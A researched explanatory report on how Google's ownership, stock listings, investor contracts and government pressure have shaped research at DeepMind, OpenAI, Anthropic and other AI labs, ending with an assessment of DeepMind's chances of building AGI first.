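The ban on military use lasted longer. Google's own AI principles ruled out work on weapons from 2018 until February 2025, when the company dropped that commitment and explained its new principles in a blog post that Hassabis co-wrote. Nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of the staff, had signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts, according to Time. The 2014 contract, whatever its terms, didn't prevent Google from agreeing in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its technology. Several employees said publicly that they had resigned over the deal, according to Axios' *Google's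 AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

### The attempts to leave

Within a few years of the sale, the founders were trying to undo it. Mallaby writes that Hassabis and Suleyman persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion to make DeepMind independent again. Lawyers and bankers then spent three years pressing Google to let the lab go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

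News reports from the time support the outline of this story. In May 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind more autonomy. DeepMind's founders had wanted a legal structure like a non-profit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI.

Google owned the lab, so the plan needed its consent. DeepMind also had almost no income from anyone else. Its British accounts for 2019 show revenue of £266 million, nearly all of it from other Alphabet companies, and a loss of £477 million. Its costs that year were therefore about:

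£266 million + £477 million = £743 million, or roughly $950 million

That was more than Google had paid for the lab. Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about a year, and an independent DeepMind would then have needed more investors or something to sell. Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it.

Hassabis apparently tried at least one other way of making money. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, says Hassabis secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind to beat the investor Jim Simons. A successful fund might have given the lab its own income, but DeepMind continued to depend on Google.

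The founders never won legal independence, but they had a good deal of freedom in practice. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* quotes remarks from the Financial Times in which Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science team, described nine years of work on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. Protein folding is the best-known example. Google accepted a £477 million loss at DeepMind in a single year, so it was not pressing the lab very hard for products.

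### The merger with Google Brain

Google became much less patient after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist* reports that ChatGPT had caught Google off guard. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that DeepMind would merge with Google Brain, an American research unit that Jeff Dean had co-founded inside Google in 2011. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind, and Dean became its chief scientist.

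The new lab's main job was to build Gemini. Hassabis organised researchers into "strike teams" that worked on shared code towards a defined result, a method he had learned in the video game industry, according to TBPN Digest. About two and a half years after the merger, Gemini overtook OpenAI's models on benchmarks.

Google also moved product work into DeepMind. The team behind the Gemini app joined the lab in October 2024. Pichai, quoted in Android Authority's *Behind the scenes* (2024), said the move would improve feedback between the teams, bring new models to the app faster and make post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, more efficient. In 2025 Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, also became Google's chief AI architect, responsible for building Gemini into the company's products.

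By March 2026 DeepMind had about 7,600 employees, according to the blog post *Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026). Headcount reveals little about the balance between research and products, because the lab had absorbed both Google Brain and the app team. Its use of compute is more informative. In Epoch AI's breakdown of Google's running chips, DeepMind had 46%, of which 17.5 points ran its models for business customers. As a share of DeepMind's own compute, that is:

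17.5 / 46 ≈ 38%

By this rough estimate, the lab used more than a third of its compute to serve businesses, not counting the Gemini app. OpenAI used about half of its compute to answer users' requests, so the estimate doesn't suggest that Google had made DeepMind unusually commercial.

### Limits on publication

DeepMind used to publish a great deal about how its systems worked. Its 2022 paper on Gato gave the size of the network and listed its training tasks. Google's first technical report on Gemini, in December 2023, did not give the size of the main models.

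In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers, that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months. One employee said DeepMind had stopped a paper that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than its rivals, especially GPT-4. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year, but it could do so and still hold back those that would help competitors most.

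AlphaFold shows a similar change outside language models. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code with the paper in 2021. When it published AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it withheld the code until November, and then let only academics use the trained model. AlphaFold 3 could predict how proteins interact with potential drugs, which made it valuable to Isomorphic Labs, the drug discovery company Alphabet spun out of DeepMind in 2021. Alphabet's commercial interest in drugs, rather than competition with ChatGPT, explains this decision, though an independent DeepMind with its own drug business might have done the same.

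### The end of the AlphaFold team

In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Over the previous year, most of the original authors had moved to other projects within the company, and nearly a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left. Some who stayed were working on enzyme design, nuclear fusion or genomics, some were on Gemini-based projects, and others had transferred to Isomorphic. "The strategy has evolved," Kohli said. DeepMind was still setting up a team for each scientific problem, but it was now also building Gemini-based systems to assist scientists and eventually automate some of their work.

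A more innocent explanation is that the project had achieved its goal. John Moult, a co-founder of the contest in which AlphaFold proved itself, told Randolph in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the decision was "not surprising". DeepMind had picked a problem with a clear test of success and passed it. The public database and prediction server are still running, and researchers elsewhere have reproduced and extended much of the work. Important questions remain, such as how proteins change shape as they function, but outside groups can work on them. DeepMind told Randolph that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier.

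The project's completion helps explain why the team broke up, but it accounts less well for where some members went. In early 2026, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Hassabis for AlphaFold, and his colleague Jonas Adler moved to Code Strike, an internal group meant to help Google catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. Jumper may have wanted the change, but it is a very clear example of Gemini drawing people away from science. In June he announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, where Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, were due to join him.

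### The reorganisation of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Google replaced the head of DeepMind. Hassabis became chair of the lab and chief scientist of Alphabet, and Kavukcuoglu took over running the lab day to day as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. On the same day Gemini's two original technical co-leads, Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left to found a company, Discovery Loop, with two other senior Google researchers. A day later staff learned that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure.

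Pichai and Hassabis gave the official reasons in staff memos, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. The main alternative account is Reuters' *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, for which reporters interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development.

| Change | Google's explanation | Other accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis became chair | He felt AGI was close and wanted time to influence how it arrives, and to work on drug discovery | He had handed the management of Gemini to deputies soon after starting it in 2023 (Reuters) |
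| Kavukcuoglu took over | He has 13 years' experience at DeepMind, and the lab has to move fast | He had the backing of Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and paid more attention to commercial uses (Reuters) |
| Dean left | He wanted to try something new | He said that outside a public company a team can make choices that aren't purely in its financial interests (New York Times interview) |
| Non-technical teams moved into Google | None given publicly | Some staff feared a further loss of autonomy (Reuters) |

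The memos don't mention that the flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed its planned June launch. Reuters reported that Google delayed it after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, connects the upheaval with the delays. Google did not blame the delays for the change of leadership, and a spokesperson told Axios that the departures of Hassabis and Dean from their posts were unconnected. The official and unofficial explanations are compatible, since Hassabis could have wanted to step back while Pichai and Brin wanted someone more focused on Gemini.

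The change of leadership may have made little difference to Gemini. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the news meant little because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. Five of the people who spoke to Reuters said he had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. Some employees saw more significance in his title, because Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu is only a senior vice president.

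The departures could matter more for the research. Three people told Reuters that staff under some of the departed leaders had unusual freedom to do work not directly related to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those teams. Discovery Loop is meant to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which has a declared public purpose as well as a duty to its shareholders. Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply computing power, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Google will therefore still help pay for some open-ended research, but in a company it doesn't run.

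### The owner or the race?

Many of these changes also happened at labs that Google does not own. OpenAI disbanded its robotics team in 2021 and concentrated on language models. In March 2023, a month before Google announced the merger, OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, training data or compute. A lab can therefore become secretive about its best model without having a parent company.

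Timing also supports this explanation. Google ordered the merger after ChatGPT had changed the competition. By then Google had owned DeepMind for nine years and had paid for its research on Go, Atari games and protein folding. Even in 2026, Reuters described DeepMind under Hassabis as pursuing a wider range of research than its rivals. If belonging to a large company were the main thing that narrows a lab's research, DeepMind's research should have been narrower than that of OpenAI and Anthropic.

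Ownership had more effect on who decided how the lab would respond. An independent DeepMind would also have felt pressure to build a chatbot, but its founders could have chosen how many people to take off other projects. Instead Pichai ordered the merger. Brin, who no longer has an executive title, told hundreds of employees in April 2026 to move faster, and he has used his influence to steer resources towards AI that can improve itself, according to Reuters. An earlier Reuters investigation found that Hassabis, by contrast, had worked against some projects that could have brought Alphabet new revenue, though his allies at Google deny that he neglected the business.

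The anonymous accounts need some caution, because people who speak to reporters during a reorganisation may have lost influence in it. Some claims also have more support than others. Four people told Reuters that Google's bureaucracy slowed its releases, but only one said that Brin had influenced resource allocation.

Counting papers would be a better test than collecting more opinions. If ownership narrowed the research, the share of DeepMind's papers on subjects other than language models should have fallen faster after 2023 than it did at independent labs. The count would have to allow for papers that labs held back, since they probably held back papers about language models more often than others.

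### What DeepMind got in return

Google's ownership most obviously gave DeepMind more compute. DeepMind's supply almost quadrupled in 2025 and was close to OpenAI's at the end of the year. In early 2026, Alphabet planned $175–185 billion of capital spending for the year, about double its 2025 total. *Google DeepMind After the Merger* claims that the vast majority of that planned spending was for DeepMind's computing, but this is hard to reconcile with Epoch's estimate that the lab has less than half of Google's running chips.

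Google's profits also meant the lab didn't have to raise money. In March 2026 Axios contrasted DeepMind with OpenAI, which was testing advertisements and expected to lose $14 billion that year. Hassabis said his lab didn't "feel any immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions" about making money from AI. Google also gives the lab an enormous audience. Pichai and Hassabis said the Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August.

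However, DeepMind has to share Google's chips with the rest of the company. One person told Reuters that leaders of the cloud business hoped Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease their disputes with the lab over chips. Two others said that shortages and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too little compute for coding, where Google later had to catch up.

Anthropic shows what an independent DeepMind might have achieved. It started in 2021, the year Google ended the talks about DeepMind's autonomy, and by the end of 2025 it had about three quarters as much compute as DeepMind, some of it rented from Google. Having built AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind could probably have raised about as much money as Anthropic did once ChatGPT had shown investors what AI might be worth. It would have had difficulty paying for the years before that, when it cost close to $1 billion a year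 to run and had hardly any customers outside Alphabet.

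## What happens to research when a lab is bought, listed or put under state pressure?

In other industries, companies produced less original research after listing on a stock exchange or joining a larger group than similar companies that stayed independent. This only partly applies to AI labs, because AI founders often keep control after a listing and a lab's chip supplier can have more influence than its shareholders. Pressure from the American government has so far affected whom a lab can sell to more than what it studies.

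### Evidence from listings and mergers

Nobody can observe how DeepMind would have developed without Google. Economists get closer to a fair comparison by studying companies that planned to list or merge but did not, for reasons that had little to do with their research.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. A plain comparison would mislead, because some companies withdraw when their research is going badly. Bernstein therefore used movements of the NASDAQ stock index during the weeks when bankers sound out investors. If the index falls, more companies withdraw, but the fall has no obvious effect of its own on what a company invents years later. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

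effect of listing = difference in later patent quality / difference in the share of companies that listed

Both differences are between companies that faced a rising market and companies that faced a falling one. Suppose 85% of the first group and 65% of the second listed, and the first group's later patents were 8% worse on average. Market luck changed the decision of a fifth of the companies, so the effect of listing on those companies would be 8% / 0.20, or 40%.

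Third Way, an American think tank, reports that the quality of companies' innovations fell by 40% over the five years after listing, measured by how often later patents cited theirs. Bernstein's 2011 draft had put the decline at 50%. The data cover nearly 40,000 patents and technology companies that filed to go public between 1985 and 2003, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013). Skilled inventors left after listing and those who stayed became less productive, but the companies also hired new inventors and bought inventions from outside. A separate study, described in *Want your company to remain innovative?* (2015), found that companies introduced more innovations after listing, but more conservative ones.

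The departures are the effect most likely to recur at AI labs, because researchers who can sell their shares no longer need the job, and rivals and investors compete to hire them. The drop in quality is less certain. Many technology companies list because they need money, whereas Anthropic already had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments months before its listing. Patents are also a poor record of AI research, because labs keep much of it secret or publish it as papers.

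Seru (2014), in *Firm boundaries matter*, applied a similar idea to takeovers. He compared companies bought by a group in a different line of business with companies whose takeovers had fallen through:

effect = (after − before, completed takeovers) − (after − before, failed takeovers)

If companies in the first group went from ten patents a year to six, and those in the second from ten to nine, the effect would be −4 − (−1), or three fewer patents a year. Seru found that the acquired companies produced fewer and less novel innovations, mainly because inventors became less productive rather than because they left. The effect was larger in corporate groups that moved money more actively between their divisions. This goes against a view, which Seru traces to the 1960s, that a head office may direct investment better than outside investors can.

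Koh, Wang and You (2020) confirmed the result for acquired companies, but also found that diversified groups got more innovation out of their research spending than single-business companies did, especially when their divisions used related technology. A takeover can therefore weaken the acquired lab and still help the group. DeepMind doesn't fit Seru's pattern well, since it did its work on Go and protein folding while Google owned it.

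Some companies buy a project in order to shut it down. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) compared acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products to those that did not. Buyers were less likely to continue the overlapping projects, particularly when they faced little competition or their own patents were far from expiring. By a conservative estimate, 5.3–7.4% of the acquisitions in the sample were attempts to stop a future competitor.

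Buyers probably shelve acquired projects less often in AI than in the drug industry. A drug company that shelves a project keeps the patent, so others can't easily continue the work, whereas an AI company that shelves a model can't stop its researchers from leaving with what they know. But a small lab whose only product competes with the buyer's is in much the same position as a drug project that overlaps with the buyer's own. Regulators hardly ever challenge purchases of start-ups, according to Letina (2024) in *Killer Acquisitions and Beyond*.

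### How an owner steers a lab

An owner's most obvious means of control is the budget. In 2019, OpenAI needed far more computing power than donations could buy. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that building a product would cover its costs but would mean "changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. Microsoft's money delayed that change of focus but did not prevent it. Three years later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the product became its focus.

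Control of chips can matter as much as control of money. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI in a share exchange that valued the lab at $250 billion. Musk's stated aim was to build data centres in orbit. SpaceX listed on the stock market later that year, and Musk kept firm control. SpaceX also rents computing power to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports terms of up to $120.5 billion in total, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. Three months at that rate would be $9.3 billion, almost as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter.

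An independent xAI might have made the same deal if it had more chips than it could use. But SpaceX also has to satisfy shareholders and fund its rockets, and the chips it rents out can't be used to train Grok. The takeover is the closest match in AI to those Seru studied, because rockets and language models are different businesses. It is too early to see the effect on research. In September, Artificial Analysis still ranked the lab above Google.

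A company can also take over a lab's research by hiring its researchers. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, including its co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Only days earlier, Inflection had announced a model that it said came close to GPT-4. After the deal, Inflection turned to selling AI tools to businesses. Its new chief executive, Sean White, said later that year that it no longer competed to build the most advanced models. Britain's competition regulator decided that the deal amounted to a merger but cleared it.

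Microsoft seems to have wanted Inflection's people rather than to remove a competitor. The result for Inflection's own models was much the same as in a killer acquisition, though the researchers could continue similar work at Microsoft.

Publication rules are easier to change than budgets, and Google's six-month delay on strategic papers shows that an owner can impose them without reorganising anything. Such restrictions also deprive other labs of a source of ideas.

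The choice of chief executive can settle all the other questions, and investors may influence it without a vote. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose members had no duty to make money for shareholders, fired Sam Altman. He returned five days later, after a campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable shares. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that two of the three directors who had fired him then resigned. The following May Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety research, left for Anthropic, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He is one former insider with a grievance, but his complaint is about research priorities, and Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

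### OpenAI, Microsoft and the right to declare AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and more than $13 billion in total by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Under an unusual exception in the contract, if OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology, and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened.

This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. The charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague to settle the dispute. Willison cites a report in The Information that the companies agreed in 2023 on a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. A very useful product could pass without being general.

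In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation kept control, and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, then worth $135 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their contract at the same time and again six months later. The table compares the terms published in OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026). The rule on research methods in the last column comes from The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

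| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who declares AGI | OpenAI, and an independent expert panel must confirm it | Payments and licence no longer depend on it |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models built after AGI | Until 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel confirms AGI, or 2030 if that is sooner | Ending, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
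| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until the panel confirms AGI | The same share until 2030, with a cap on the total |

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to The Irish Times. In September 2026, OpenAI's president said the company had reached AGI. Under the 2025 terms, that statement could have started a costly dispute. If OpenAI had formally declared AGI and the panel had agreed, the payments would have stopped and Microsoft would have lost its rights to the research methods. Under the April terms, his statement had no financial consequences for either company.

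Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods matter most for who leads. In 2025 they covered models that OpenAI intended only for internal use, which public rankings miss. As OpenAI stops transferring this research to Microsoft, it keeps more of any internal lead to itself.

The contract had also restricted research at Microsoft, which did not gain the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners until October 2025. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, its models had to stay below a size limit, which was well above the largest systems of the day. By June 2026 Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, had become its competitor and was building its own frontier models, according to Sweezy (2026), in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

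OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that it will not go ahead for now because of mounting safety risks (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026). A listing could strain the Foundation's control. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares at a good price, OpenAI might ask the state attorneys general who had approved it to change the terms.

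### Anthropic on the stock market

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, selling 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record, according to the Associated Press. It kept most of the control away from the buyers. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors | One vote per share |
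| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on limited matters |
| F | The seven co-founders jointly | 50.1% of votes on general matters |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to balance shareholders' interests against the company's mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) sets out the original design, in which the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston says the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive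 of the drug company Novartis.

The trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, but it can replace directors until the board is willing to. However, Fortune reported in June that a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement, and the AI commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the later share filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Zvi expects the founders to run the company for a long time, and sees the trust as a sensible governance body rather than one devoted to AI safety. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left, which makes a hostile takeover slower.

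Public shareholders therefore have little power to change Anthropic's research by voting. They can still sell, and a falling share price makes it harder to pay researchers in stock. Customers have more direct influence. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic told investors that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Both facts predate the listing, so a similar safety figure next year would not show that shareholders caused it, though a clear fall would be more informative.

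Amazon and Google have influence of another kind. After the listing, Amazon was to own 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's share would be 23.8% if it converted all its loans into stock. Neither company's shares carry general voting rights, but both companies supply Anthropic with chips and sell its models:

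- Anthropic has committed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $110 billion on Amazon's, whether or not it uses them, according to figures that Zvi quotes from The Wall Street Journal.
- In 2025 about 47% of Anthropic's revenue, or $2.16 billion, came through the two companies' marketplaces. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) puts their fees at about 16 cents in each dollar of those sales.

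Anthropic acknowledges that such ties could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute. Its best protection is buying from several competing suppliers, including SpaceX and Microsoft. Google also depends on Anthropic. Its stake was worth about $150 billion at $83 a share, so it gains if Anthropic does well, even at the expense of Google's own lab. Amazon's and Google's chips differ from Nvidia's, so Anthropic's engineers have to spend time making its models run well on each kind, which is probably the clearest effect these suppliers have on its technical work.

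### The promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, reproduced in the policy database AGORA, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. According to Time, most of the charter was written by Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic, the rival to which the promise would most plausibly apply.

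The trigger is very sensitive to small differences in judgement. If a project's chance of reaching AGI in any one year is *p*, its chance within two years is:

1 − (1 − p)²

No forecaster can distinguish a yearly chance of 25% from one of 30%, but 25% gives a result of 44%, which means OpenAI can continue competing, while 30% gives 51%, which means it should stop.

Another problem is that the trigger measures how close a project is to AGI rather than how far ahead it is of other labs. Two years is far longer than any recent lead, so if one leading lab meets the condition, its closest rivals probably do too. OpenAI would then have to decide which lab was ahead by a few weeks. It would be absurd for OpenAI to have to give up its own research when Claude Fable 5.2 came out and restart it eight days later, and a fairer test would need internal scores that labs don't publish.

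Disagreement about what AGI means makes the promise even easier to avoid. If OpenAI reached AGI in September, as its president believes, no other project can get there first. If AGI requires a system without serious gaps, OpenAI can argue that nobody is close enough. OpenAI also has to judge whether a competitor is value-aligned, and it has a strong commercial reason to say no.

OpenAI has at least made its promise to step aside less prominent. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new statement of the company's aims published in April, omits the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Willison found the charter unchanged since at least March 2019. A workable version of the promise would name an outside judge, set a specific test and define assistance, for example as lending chips or sharing safety research.

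### Government pressure

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that it would not use the model for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of military systems. The courts have disagreed about whether it could:

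- On 27 August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a designation was unlawful retaliation, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* notes.
- On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

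The designation has not left Anthropic short of money. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year, though nobody knows how much it would have earned without the designation. The appeals court's reasoning could still affect research, because every lab that trains and updates its own models can influence them. A lab that wants military customers might therefore put less work into limits that it controls itself, or build separate military versions whose settings the government controls. Refusing the government's terms can lose a lab customers, but accepting them can drive away researchers. Google lost several employees over its own deal with the Pentagon.

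Congress is considering more direct control. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | What is distinctive about it |
| --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards |
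| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended harm to others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Rules about releasing models affect research mainly through revenue. If the government held back a finished model for three months, the lab would earn less from it but could keep using it to build the next one, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Labs would then have more reason to invest in research automation, which helps them even when they can't sell the model. Limits on capability growth would affect research directly, as would the waiting period Amodei has proposed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, far longer than most leads last.

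### What each change would favour

The forecasts below assume that the change happens and that competition between labs stays about as intense as it is now.

| Change | Research it would favour | Research it would starve | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival buys a lab or hires most of its staff | The rival's main model | The lab's own competing model | High |
| A company in another business buys a lab | Work useful to the owner's products | Open-ended projects without a sponsor at head office | Moderate |
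| A lab lists and investors gain control | Coding and office agents, frequent releases | Projects that take years to show results | Moderate |
| A lab lists and its founders keep control | Much the same research as before, plus purchases of start-ups | Projects that depend on a few senior people who leave | Low |
| The government punishes limits on military use | Cybersecurity and military versions | Safeguards that only the developer controls | Low |
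| The government must approve releases | Testing, monitoring and research automation | Small, frequent upgrades | Moderate |

The first forecast is the safest, because a company rarely pays for two competing flagship models for long, and Inflection's case followed this forecast within a year. The forecast for a founder-controlled lab is the least certain, because the best evidence about listings comes from companies that went public before 2004. Anthropic will provide a test. If Bernstein's pattern holds there, its senior researchers should start leaving once they can sell their shares, at a noticeably higher rate than OpenAI's, and Anthropic should buy more of its new ideas from outside.

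## How likely is Google DeepMind to be first?

DeepMind has perhaps a 10–20% chance of building the first system that meets its own "Competent AGI" standard, and perhaps a 20–30% chance of building the first one above the human median in all ten faculties on its list. The lab has the chips, money and research experience to be first. But for most of 2026 its models were behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's, especially at the programming that helps a lab build its next model. This lag matters less the later the first proto-AGI arrives.

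### Chips, cash and a wide range of research

Google can afford expensive failures. DeepMind had about as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, and Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* puts Alphabet's expected spending on AI infrastructure and related projects at around $205 billion for 2026. During the year Google abandoned a flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. In Bloomberg's *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, an analyst estimates that training such a model can cost as much as $400 million. As a share of the year's spending, that is:

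$0.4 billion / $205 billion ≈ 0.2%

The months that Google lost on the model were a much more serious cost.

Alphabet's money has limits. Acento's *Salto en capacidades de IA se debe al autodesarrollo*, a Spanish version of a Financial Times interview with DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports that Alphabet is now burning cash quickly after years of generating it. In October, Alphabet lost half a trillion dollars of market value in one day after investors expressed doubts about its spending plans. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have to satisfy investors, and neither has income from a search engine.

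DeepMind has worked on more kinds of AI than its rivals, including game-playing programs, protein prediction, robotics and world models, which simulate how an environment changes in response to actions. Google built Gemini from the beginning to handle images and other media as well as text. Hassabis told Albergotti (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*, that a proper assistant has to understand the physical world around its user, and that a robot needs the same ability. Building Gemini this way meant a slower start, which Albergotti thinks made Google look further behind than it was.

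However, proto-AGI has to be one general system, and much of DeepMind's best-known work is not part of Gemini. Hassabis said in the same interview that AlphaFold had needed its own architecture, and that deep scientific problems would probably require specialised systems for a while. DeepMind's experience with Go and proteins therefore improves its chances of being first only if it makes Gemini better.

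Google's data may be more directly useful. *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, a ranking by the forecasting company FutureSearch, puts Google first for data because of Search, YouTube, Gmail and Docs. It puts Anthropic last for data but first for model quality, and sensibly concludes that data matters less than people think.

### From first place to tenth and back

In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and at less than half the running cost (Dias, 2026, *Nothing is on Fire at Google*). Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and in April Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged hundreds of employees to move faster. In May, Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June.

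The Gemini model never arrived. In late June Google changed the model's training data to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini launch delayed as tech falls short of internal goals*, which summarises a Bloomberg report based on ten current and former employees.

Digital Trends' *Google's next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* gives more of Bloomberg's explanation. DeepMind, Google Cloud, Android and other teams had competing priorities and ran overlapping coding projects. Google had also once restricted its engineers' use of Gemini for writing software, so they had less chance to experiment with it. By July, Google expected its engineers to use AI and said AI generated about 75% of its production code, but some engineers could not get enough computing capacity. Anthropic's figure for September was over 90%, although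 the two companies may count code differently.

These obstacles are more worrying for DeepMind than one late release, because a lab whose engineers were slow to adopt coding agents, and still have to ration them, gets less help building its next model.

Outside opinion of Google DeepMind was lowest in late summer. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini was finished, that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and that its chances had fallen back to zero, as Stephen Morris recalls in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, an Arabic version of the interview with Kavukcuoglu. On 3 September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the best of these cheaper models ranked tenth on the Intelligence Index. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote "gemini who?" when his lab had just overtaken Google.

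Google's staff disagreed about whether Gemini 4 would fix this. Some people with access to it told Bloomberg that it did better on benchmarks than in everyday use, that its coding was uneven and that it was not very good at the visual design of apps and websites. Two of them thought Google had tuned it too closely to benchmarks. Another employee said there was a "large consensus" inside the company that Gemini 4 was at the frontier, and denied that it had trouble with messy, real-world code. Google also rejected the criticism.

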